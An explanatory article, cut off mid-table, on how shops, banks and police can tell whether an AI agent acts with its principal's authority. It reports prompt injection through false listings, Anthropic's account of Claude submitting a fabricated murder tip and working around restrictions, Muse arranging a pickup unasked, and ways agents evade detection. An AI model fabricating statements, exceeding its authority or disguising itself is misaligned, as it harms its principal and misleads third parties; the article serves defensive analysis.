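# Can third parties tell when an AI agent is acting against its own principal?

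## Four ways an agent can lack its principal's authority

An agent acts for a person or organisation, called the principal. Anyone else the agent deals with is a third party. When a daughter pays her father's electricity bill from his account, she is his agent and the electricity company is the third party. Third parties had trouble checking an agent's authority long before computers. The company didn't hear the father tell his daughter what she could spend, so it has to judge her authority from her word, the fact that the payment clears, and whatever it already knows about him.

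Some agents are now computer programs. An AI agent joins a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to software that can open a web page, fill in a form, send a message or pay. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot helps someone word an email, whereas an agent can read a coworker's message, work out how its user would probably want to answer, and send the reply. When such a program tries to buy something, the shop has the same problem as the electricity company in telling whether it has its principal's genuine authorisation.

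*The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, starts from the common-law idea of actual authority. Authority can be express, as when someone tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for Saturday at up to $400 each. It can also be implied, as when someone asks for the regular grocery order every Sunday and leaves the details to the agent. The limits the principal sets are the agent's scope. Courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems when the firm wrote, but it expects the threshold question in any dispute to be whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it.

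### What consumer agents can do in late 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults, in September 2026. Meta says Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse within a month and a half, and that about 25% of them use it on any given day. Shopping is the most common use. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and the average purchase is over $200.

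OpenAI's equivalent is a set of assistants called Dots. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company launched them in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 tier on December 2. They browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In one everyday example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

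OpenAI's design still requires the user to approve each payment. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a digital wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan. Steele also notes that OpenAI wants to give agents more control in time. Other systems already aim to do so. The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes services that keep a final human confirmation from "set and forget" purchasing, which suits re-orders, subscriptions and cheaper goods.

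Agents still make only a small share of retail purchases. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy unit Accenture Song, estimated that they made under 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and thought they could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Black Friday, about one order in 6,150. People mostly used AI that weekend to get advice, then bought for themselves.

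Agent orders are growing fast, though, and they are large. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers merchants whose orders the company screens for fraud. In the last days of November, agent orders at these merchants were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, though that base must have been tiny. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Forter has an interest in the subject because it sells services to shops that worry about agents, but its average is close to the one Meta gave investors.

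### Ruth and her agent

An invented example will help distinguish the failures. Ruth, who is retired, lets an AI agent buy household goods for her, up to $100 each, without asking her before every purchase. She doesn't want to pay more than she has to.

In case one, a stranger gets hold of Ruth's card number and has his own agent shop with it. The agent names Ruth as its principal, but its real principal is the thief, and it may well be doing exactly what he told it to do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a seller needs to know who the principal is, or at least who will guarantee the payment, whether the buyer is a person or a program. It also considers agents whose principals tell them to withhold or lie about who the principal is. Training a model to be honest should work against such lies, but a shop can't see how the agent at its checkout was trained.

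In case two, the agent really is Ruth's, but it exceeds its scope by buying an item for $240. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the business version of this an "unsanctioned transaction", in which an agent agrees a deal with another organisation without its principal's authorisation. This can happen without an attack, because the principal may have changed or withdrawn a permission and the change may not have reached the agent in time. Ruth might have lowered her limit from $300 to $100 that morning. The mistake becomes expensive when the other side acts on it by shipping goods or setting stock aside, and if both sides are automated, the deal can go through before a person can step in.

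In 2025, *AI Agents and the Law* treated the "errant agent problem" as a fairly minor concern. An agent with an undesired plan would have to get through a series of websites, most of which require an authenticated user and a means of payment, and those requirements would act as a second line of defence. But an agent with access to a password manager and a card can easily meet both requirements, which leaves the user's own approval as the main obstacle. Ruth has waived her approval for anything up to $100, so whatever enforces that limit has to work every time.

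Case three is harder to spot. Ruth's agent finds two products that would suit her, one at $60 and one at $95. An outside seller on the shop's site has written in the listing for the $95 product that the maker has discontinued the cheaper one. This is false. The agent pays $95, which is under the limit and for the right sort of goods. This is misuse within scope: the authority permits the act on its face, and the act still works against the principal. (If the shop itself wrote the false line, the third party is the source of the trouble, and one can hardly expect it to raise the alarm.)

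Agents can go wrong like this even when their instructions are innocent. In one such task in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a user is delighted with a job offer and wants to start the following Monday. The agent fails if it types the user's name in the signature block without reviewing the terms, or if it signs without warning the user about clauses that may be unfair. The employer then receives a contract with a signature that the user did want to give.

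In case four, a man telephones Ruth and tricks her into having her agent pay him. The payment is outside the standing arrangement for household goods, but Ruth herself gives the new instruction and the agent carries it out faithfully. Banks call the human version authorised payment fraud, in which the account holder is deceived into ordering the payment. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic Agents Confront and Combat Fraud as Scams Accelerate*, checks on logins and individual transactions work well against stolen credentials and abnormal spending. Scams are harder to catch because the intention behind the payment appears legitimate.

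Strictly speaking, Ruth's agent has authority for both the $95 purchase and the payment to the caller, so a lawyer might object to calling either a lack of authority. They belong here because Ruth would have refused both if she had known the facts, and because a third party who wants to protect her has to worry about them too. Hogan Lovells asks whether a merchant can reliably verify the agent, the user behind it and the scope of its permission. A shop or bank could correctly verify all three and still take part in cases three and four.

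*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) divides the cases differently, into five attack scenarios: agent impersonation, scope violation, a compromised agent, malicious delegation (the misuse of delegated spending authority) and abnormal agent behaviour. Impersonation is close to case one, and scope violation is case two. But a single bad purchase could fall under three of the headings, because a compromised agent is a cause and abnormal behaviour is a symptom. The list also has no clear place for Ruth's telephone caller, where the agent works properly and the human is deceived.

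### Who sees what

The shop and the bank each see a different slice of Ruth's affairs.

| | What the shop sees | What the bank sees | What only Ruth knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: a stranger's agent uses her card | An order in Ruth's name with a working card number, perhaps for delivery to a new address | A charge to Ruth's card from an ordinary shop | This is not her agent, and she ordered nothing |
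| Case two: her agent buys an item for $240 | A $240 order from her usual account, to her usual address | A $240 charge that her credit covers | Her limit was $100, and she never agreed to more |
| Case three: her agent pays $95 because of a false listing | An unremarkable $95 order | An unremarkable $95 charge | She would have taken the $60 product |
| Case four: a caller persuades her to have the agent pay him | Nothing, since the money goes to the caller and no shop takes part | A payment on Ruth's own instruction, probably to someone she has never paid before | A man telephoned, and what he told her |

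The shop may not know that software placed the order. On Forter's network, 80% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through the store's ordinary pages, where the agent browses, fills the cart and pays much as a shopper would. The login is also weak evidence of who is ordering. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the company Nametag, says customers prove who they are when they set up an account and then rarely have to do it again. If someone else is using the account, he says, the retailer "can't help but think it's you".

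Unlike the shop, the bank has the payment history, but it typically gets the merchant's name and the amount, with little about the goods. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In case two, the bank is missing one number, $100. Ruth's agent has that number, and the agent's provider may have stored it. Several payment schemes propose to pass it on in a mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what the principal authorised.

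The last column is less reliable than it looks. Ruth knows she would have preferred the $60 product, but she doesn't know that the maker still sells it, and she may never find out. As long as she believes the caller's story, she would tell anyone who asked that she wants the payment made. Some principals also lie. *AI Agents and the Law* warns of principals who hide behind an agent, make a risky deal, and back out if it goes against them. So a shop can't simply believe a customer who says "my agent was never allowed to buy that."

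Something like case two happened within weeks of Muse's launch, except that the principal was the seller. Matt Robb, in Toronto, was using Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) recounts that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Muse's reply suggested that Robb was at home, and that the buyer, who was the third party here, waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

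Robb had allowed Muse to answer Marketplace messages and expected it to ask again before a visit. Muse may have exceeded its scope, or it may have used a permission that was wider than Robb understood. This was still unclear when Sood wrote, and Meta was investigating. If the company that built the agent had to investigate to find out, the buyer had little chance of telling from a friendly exchange about a keyboard.

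### Malice, error and manipulation

Suppose the shop notices the $240 order and wonders about it. Somebody may have stolen the credentials of Ruth's agent and be using them to make purchases. The agent may have made a mistake, if it misread "$100 each" or lost track of the limit in a long conversation. Or somebody may have manipulated the agent through something it read.

The usual term for this last one is prompt injection. Somebody plants text where an AI agent will read it, such as a product description or an email, to change what the agent does. The text can be a command to buy the premium version or a false statement aimed at shopping agents, such as the one about the discontinued product in case three. If the seller had merely forgotten to update the listing, there would be no injection, but Ruth would still be $35 worse off. Callsign, which sells fraud detection to banks, points out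 that an injection produces nothing like a failed login, and that access with a stolen agent credential looks entirely valid. It cites tests by the security company Zscaler in which four of 26 AI models made payments when manipulated. Most of the models did not, but a shop generally can't tell which model it is dealing with.

In all of these cases, the shop receives the same order, with an item number, an address and a payment. Nothing in it shows why the agent chose as it did. The evidence for that is in the agent's instructions, the pages it read before ordering and the logs its provider keeps, and the shop has none of these.

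A commercial interest could bias an agent just as invisibly. Meta plans to earn a fee on transactions that Muse helps arrange, and expects businesses to pay it. There is no sign that Muse steers people towards more expensive goods, but if an agent did, its orders would look the same to shops as any others.

Quite possibly, nothing is wrong. Ruth may have told her agent an hour ago that $240 was fine for a new vacuum cleaner. Payment Expert (2026) imagines an agent that makes a payment at 3am to optimise a subscription cycle, and asks whether that falls within the user's mandate, which it might. The law firm Freshfields (2026) observes that agents can legitimately produce suspicious-looking patterns of activity within seconds, so fraud systems built around human habits need to learn what ordinary agent behaviour is.

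Two more terms are useful for judging any check that tries to sort these orders. The base rate is the share of all transactions that are unauthorised, which is probably low. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at about one in 10,000 payment transactions, but that figure covers payments of every kind, and the rate for agent purchases may be quite different. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate transactions that a check wrongly flags. When unauthorised orders are rare, even a check with a low false alarm rate can stop more legitimate orders than unauthorised ones. Merchants may accept that for a while. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to use their existing fraud controls and bot detection to block agents until there is a reliable and accepted way to prove that a cardholder authorised an agent's purchase.

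## Recognising that a customer is an AI agent

A shop has to know which of its customers are AI agents before it can block them or give them a separate checkout. Some agents identify themselves, but the shop has to detect the others from the traces they leave on its website. A business that answers the phone has little evidence except the caller's voice.

### Agents that identify themselves

A browser sends every website a short text giving its name and version, called the user agent string ("agent" here means the browser). A company can put the name of its AI agent in the string and publish the internet addresses the agent uses, so that websites can check the claim. The string alone proves little, since anyone can copy it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria explain in *FP-Agent* (2026) that agents often run in ordinary browsers built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, and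 send the same string as a human visitor's browser. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, its traffic also comes from the user's home connection. Picture puzzles meant to keep software out are unreliable too, because the model behind an agent can solve some of them.

Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, identifies an agent by a digital signature instead of a name that anyone can copy. The company behind the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. When the agent requests a page, it uses the secret key to sign parts of the request, such as the shop's web address and the time. The shop, or a firm that screens its traffic, looks up the published key and checks the signature. A fraudster without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and copying an old one doesn't help much because it is valid only for one shop and soon expires.

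A valid signature shows whose software sent the request. Signing is voluntary, so the recipient can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Wang and colleagues listed four agents that did not take part at the time: the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, and two open-source tools, Browser Use and Skyvern. Even agents that do take part can choose when to sign.

Wang and colleagues also tested the free controls for blocking AI bots offered by Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites. They switched the controls on at a test site and sent seven agents to it, and six completed every task. Cloudflare refused some requests linked to Claude for Chrome and Comet, but those came from the providers' servers, and the agents kept working in the user's browser. It fully blocked only Manus, a Meta agent listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, probably because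 Manus had identified itself. A shop that relies on such declarations will turn away only the agents that identify themselves. Cloudflare's paid service may do better.

### Traces of the browser and of behaviour

A web page can read details of a visitor's browser, such as the screen size, installed fonts and time zone, which together form a browser fingerprint. It can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, which gives a behavioural fingerprint. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds on a website they built, where visitors booked a flight, shopped, or replied in a forum. Seven AI agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 undergraduates made 546 in total. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the visits to sort them into eight classes, one for each agent and one for humans, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

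They scored the program by F1, a measure that falls when the program misses members of a class or wrongly includes others, and has a maximum of 1. Browser fingerprints alone gave 0.82, largely because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same machine. Behaviour alone gave 0.999, and the two together gave 1.000.

Agents use the mouse and keyboard differently from people. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the thing it was about to click, instead of travelling across the screen as a person's does. People type slowly and unevenly, and often press the next key before letting go of the last. Browser Use left about five thousandths of a second between keys. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without any keystrokes, and when the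 researchers told it to type, it left almost no gap between keys.

A perfect score suggests that there were no false alarms, but the test included only about 109 human visits. Even if these were independent, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of nearly 3%, and they weren't independent, since each student made several visits. Students are also a narrow sample of shoppers. If Ruth dictates her searches or lets her browser fill in her address, a detector trained on undergraduates could mistake her for software.

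False alarms matter here too, because agents are still rare. At Manic's Black Friday rate of about one agent order in 6,150, a detector that caught every agent but also flagged 1% of human shoppers would flag about 61 people for each agent. If agents made 10% of purchases, as Oteh thinks they could in 2027, the same detector would flag about one person for every 11 agents and could be quite useful.

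The program did worse on tasks it had not been trained on. The table gives its F1 scores when Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Features | All tasks seen in training | Forum unseen | Shopping unseen | Flight booking unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Browser and behaviour | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The strong result in the second row may come partly from the set-up. The students used their own computers, while the agents that run locally used a few laboratory machines. A program that learns to recognise those machines will score well without learning much about agents. Wang and colleagues warn that human and agent browser fingerprints may overlap in practice, even though they didn't in the study's data. On a real shop's site, for example, Ruth and her agent might use the same laptop.

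Speed was less of a problem, because a shop could often recognise an agent before it reached the checkout. With both kinds of fingerprint, accuracy levelled off after about a minute of activity, and most of the agents took up to three minutes to complete a task.

New agents are harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues did not design their program to identify an agent it had never seen, although they think the broad differences between agents and people may carry over. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested a related problem, in which a website's operator already knows that a visitor is an agent and wants to find out which language model is driving it. They had 14 models carry out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, using the same software to operate the browser each time, and recorded only the clicks, keystrokes and other actions,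 along with their timing. The best-recognised model reached an F1 of 96%, and the lowest result was 45%, far above the 7% that guessing would give.

Then they left one model out of the training data and tested whether the program could tell that its visits came from something unfamiliar. They scored this using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored only somewhat above 0.60 for most models. It reached 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks, but fell to 0.38 on another for Seed-2.0-Lite, which had been the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data. Accuracy also fell to near chance when the researchers changed the software that connects the model to the browser. Training the program on both versions of that software restored most of the lost accuracy. A shop relying on such a program would have to keep collecting examples as new agents and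 versions came out.

Part of the explanation may be that these programs mainly detect automation software. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) sorted visits into humans, traditional bots and agents driven by language models, and needed only five behavioural features to reach an F1 of at least 0.99. The signal came from how browser-automation software generates clicks and keystrokes, and the model's reasoning contributed little. This helps shops today because many agents use Playwright or similar software. But a developer could remove much of the signal by changing that software without changing the model. For example, they could add curved mouse paths and uneven typing, which doesn't sound very difficult.

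Websites can adapt too. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their program performed much worse, but it largely recovered once they retrained it on delayed visits. The retrained program relied less on timing and more on what the agents did and where they clicked. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines behaviour in the browser with traces in the network connection, such as the timing of traffic and the way the visitor's software sets up an encrypted link. An agent's developer would then have to disguise both the agent's behaviour and its connection.

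Better recognition can also harm the principal. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result as a security risk, because a dishonest website that knows which model is visiting can pick an attack that works on that model. The seller in case three could show the false listing only to the agents most likely to believe it.

### AI callers on the telephone

Suppose Ruth's agent phones a plumber to arrange a visit. The plumber hears a voice, perhaps with an odd pause before each answer, and sees a telephone number, but has no browser or mouse movements to examine.

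In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a voice with natural-sounding hesitations. The person who answered gave no sign of noticing that the caller was a machine. After criticism, Google said that Duplex would identify itself on calls. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Such rules help with companies that intend to comply, but a fraudster's voice agent will not identify itself.

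In the United States, phone companies can also digitally sign a call to vouch that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. This helps against faked numbers, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program is speaking. Ruth's agent could call from a number she is entitled to use, and the call could still be signed.

Unlike a website, the plumber can ask whether he is talking to a computer, which works if the agent's developer has trained it to answer honestly. He could also try odd questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasquini and colleagues, who sent carefully chosen queries to applications built on language models and identified the underlying model with over 95% accuracy across 42 versions. That work used text, though, and a tradesman on the phone is unlikely to run through a list of test questions, which might also offend a human customer. Hanging up on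 every artificial voice would exclude people who can't speak and sometimes use a speech synthesiser to make calls.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent sent a police department a false statement about a murder, and nobody at the department knew that an AI had written it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026).

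Anthropic assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. According to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips from the public. At 11:27 p.m. it submitted a tip saying that it might have information, and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named the street given on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The model had seen nobody, and Anthropic pointed out that the page didn't contain a description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent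 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also mentions the missing description.

The police website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide detectives. It stayed there for more than ten weeks. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police only then looked through the website's records and found it, the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports instead that only the notification email went to spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

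The spam filter kept detectives from spending time on the tip, but the police have not explained why the filter flagged it. The reason could have been the vague wording or something technical about the submission. Either way, a spam label means only that a message looks like junk, and people write junk too. The filter didn't alert anyone that an AI agent was filling in the form, that Anthropic was running the agent, or that the sighting was made up.

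A detective reading the tip might have noticed that it referred to a description the page didn't give. This check works whoever wrote the tip, but it isn't conclusive, because a real witness might have read a description in a newspaper. If the filter flags short, vague messages sent late at night, it could also bury a tip from a frightened person who really saw something.

Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs, which the police could not see. Anthropic says that this and the other cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. Most of the cases show what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Anthropic notified the agencies involved, began changing its training,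 and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. These measures are sensible, but they all depend on the company that runs the agent, so they don't help a website that receives a form from somebody else's agent.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

An agent's developer may have a commercial reason not to disclose that it is an agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The public dispute between the two companies began in November 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

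Amazon complained that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and passed for an ordinary Chrome browser. It argued that a company offering to shop in other people's stores should do so openly and stay out if the store refuses. It also raised concerns about the security of its customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Comet's assistant has the same permissions as the user because it acts for the user, with their login and on their instructions. It argued that customers who may shop on Amazon themselves should not need Amazon's consent to have software do it for them, and it accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

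Amazon won a court order in March 2026 barring Perplexity's shopping tools from its site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim that the tool had accessed its servers in breach of computer-hacking laws. The court reasoned that it is the user who accesses the site through the agent, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The court also held that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

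Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left its decision in place, so Perplexity can keep shopping on Amazon for its users (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continued after the August ruling (Begeek, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026). Rijo concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. This may go too far, because the court was assessing, before any trial, how likely Amazon was to win under hacking law.

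Both companies have a point. If an agent looks like Ruth's browser, Amazon can't apply extra checks and may mistake the agent's choices for Ruth's. But an agent that declares itself is easy to block, as Manus was at Wang and colleagues' test site. A shop that blocks every declared agent gives developers a good reason to stop declaring them. The ruling weakens one legal threat against undeclared agents but gives no one a new reason to sign.

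Amazon may well be able to detect Comet anyway. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Comet was recognisable because it pasted text and jumped straight to its click targets. But this behaviour shows only that Comet is present, not whether it is acting against its principal.

### The same fingerprint for Ruth and the thief

Even if a shop could recognise every agent without error, it wouldn't know which one Ruth sent if she and the thief in case one used the same product. Their two agents would fill in forms in the same way, and both could carry a valid signature from the same company.

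In cases two and three the software really is Ruth's, just as it is when it buys washing powder within her limit, so even recognising it correctly every time doesn't separate the good orders from the bad ones. An undeclared Comet session may be buying exactly what its user asked for, and a thief who types in Ruth's card number by hand will correctly be recognised as human.

The Philadelphia case shows the same gap outside shopping. If the police had known at once that Claude had filled in their form, they could reasonably have been suspicious. But a real witness who writes poor English might also ask an AI agent to report what she saw. To tell her tip from the invented one, the police would have to know whether a person had asked the agent to send it and what that person had said.

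If a customer has shopped by hand for ten years and an agent suddenly appears on the account, the shop might reasonably raise the account's fraud score, but only slightly, since millions of people have just set up Muse and most of them were presumably entitled to. Recognising an agent is mainly useful because the shop can then ask it for something it would never ask of a human customer, such as a credential that names its principal.

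## Checking whom the agent acts for

A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for a credential, a digitally signed statement that shows who the agent is or whom it acts for. Ordinary software already uses something similar. Suppose Ruth wants an online calendar to read her flight bookings. The airline asks her to log in and approve, then gives the calendar a token, a piece of data that lets it see her itinerary without knowing her password. Many such arrangements use the OAuth standard. A related standard, OpenID Connect, lets one company confirm a user's identity to another, as when someone logs in to a shop with a Google account.

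### From Ruth's login to a signed delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends these two standards to AI agents. Ruth first logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers her agent there, though the agent's maker could do this in the background. Three tokens then describe the arrangement. The provider signs an ID token, which identifies Ruth. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can document its abilities and limits. Ruth signs a delegation token, which authorises this agent to act for her. It can contain spending limits, an expiry time and a web address where a shop can check whether she has withdrawn it.

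The delegation token also refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash, which is a short code computed from data. Any change to the data produces a different code. If the stranger in case one swapped in his own agent's token, the hash wouldn't match, and changing the hash to match would invalidate Ruth's signature.

The shop's software looks up the public keys of Ruth and her provider and uses them to verify the signatures, much as it would for a signed web request. It compares the hashes and checks the expiry time and whether Ruth has withdrawn the token. It must also confirm that the agent at its checkout is the one the tokens describe. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call attaching a genuine ID to a different agent "instance spoofing". One defence is to send the agent a random number to sign with its own secret key. Without such a step, the token is a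 bearer credential, which works for anyone who holds a copy.

Even if all these checks succeed, the shop still has to trust the provider that vouched for Ruth. A valid signature shows only that somebody used Ruth's key, usually but not necessarily Ruth.

Revocation is harder to check than expiry, because the expiry time is in the token but the shop can learn of a revocation only by asking. If Ruth lowered her limit this morning and the shop last asked yesterday, it will accept the old limit. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) lets a business rely on a recent stored answer when the risk is low and requires a live check when it is high. Short expiry times also help, because an old permission then lapses even if nobody revokes it.

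Ruth's agent might also pass part of a job to another agent, such as one that specialises in comparing prices. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires the shop to validate the whole chain of delegations, in which nobody can grant more authority than they hold. If Ruth allows $100, the second agent can get at most $100. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets a service cap the length of the chain.

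Ordinary OAuth fits this poorly because, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, it assumes a user who is present to consent and a single step of delegation. Developers who use it unchanged tend either to have the agent replay the user's own token, so the shop can't tell Ruth from her agent, or to give the agent a long-lived key with very broad permissions. In April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that a third party could verify cryptographically.

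### What each proposal can prove

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. They chose instances because two sessions of the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID could link to the system's documentation, to past incidents, and to any agent that created the instance. It would not normally name the user, since they think a user identifier may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. A shop could therefore learn that an agent has a history of complaints but not whom it works for.

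Such an ID could still help after the event. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, and the telephone company records each caller's ID, so the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The ID would not help the plumber from the previous section during the call, because the plumber hears only a voice.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a list of approved agents to the signed web requests described earlier. According to VentureBeat, the shop or a firm that screens its traffic checks each signature against Visa's registry. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare also rejects a signature if it has seen its one-time code before, and reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. In their example, the signature is valid for an hour.

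Lohe and Allen describe that example as a request on behalf of a specific Visa cardholder. But the signature covers the shop's address, the page, the times, the key, the one-time code and the tag, none of which identifies a cardholder, so the link to Ruth has to come from elsewhere. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions separate signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment. Visa explained when it launched the protocol that the consumer data can show whether she has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before.

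Ruth's bank gets stronger evidence than the shop does. Visa uses passkeys, which are secret keys that a phone or computer stores and that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. In the European programme, Visa (2026) says, a passkey ties each transaction to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. (Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent go further in recording what the user authorised.)

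The Authority Protocol is for organisations and comes from ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment services. Blackburn and colleagues, who are ChainIT executives, start from a problem that companies had before AI. A finance director with an authentic login can still make a wrong payment, either because the company has changed the director's delegation since granting it or because somebody altered the invoice's bank details after the director approved it.

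Their protocol keeps a versioned record of who may act for the organisation, for what purpose and up to what amount. An agent's grant is only evidence that somebody gave it authority, so the system checks the current record before each payment. It then computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee and the amount, and reserves the money from the budget so that two simultaneous payments can't both use the last $500. Finally, it issues a single-use credential for that transaction. If someone changes the payee's account number after approval, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies.

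*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) likewise ties a signature to one action. The design is for coding agents, which publish software and run cloud services for developers, but a shop could use the same structure.

| Proposal | What it can prove | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems (Chan and colleagues) | Which instance of an AI system this is, and facts about it such as past incidents | Any service, person or agent that deals with it, and investigators later | Proposal |
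| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | That this user's key signed a delegation to this agent, with these limits | Any service that trusts the identity provider | Proposal built on existing standards |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | That Visa has approved the agent, with optional data about the customer and the card | The shop, or the firm that screens its traffic | Live at participating shops |
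| Agent Authenticator (Ganesan) | That a protected key signed this action under a mandate that a person approved | A service where the agent has registered | Design without a full implementation |
| Authority Protocol (Blackburn and colleagues) | That an organisation's current rules permit this exact transaction | The payment system, before money moves, and the other party | Vendor's description of its architecture |

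### An Agent Authenticator assertion, field by field

Ganesan treats the agent as untrusted, because anything it reads might contain an attack. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the keys in secure hardware on Ruth's laptop. When her agent first registers with a shop, the authenticator creates a key for that shop alone and shows Ruth a draft mandate in plain language. She signs the mandate with the passkey on her phone. The shop stores the agent's public key and links it to her account.

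When the agent tries to buy the $60 product, the shop sends a random challenge, and the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the mandate permits the request, the authenticator signs data called an assertion.

| Field | In this purchase | What the shop checks |
|---|---|---|
| Service identifier and origin | The shop's web address | It matches the shop's own address |
| Challenge | The random value the shop has just sent | It is fresh, and nobody has used it before |
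| Credential identifier | The key Ruth's agent uses at this shop | The shop has it on file, and nobody has revoked it |
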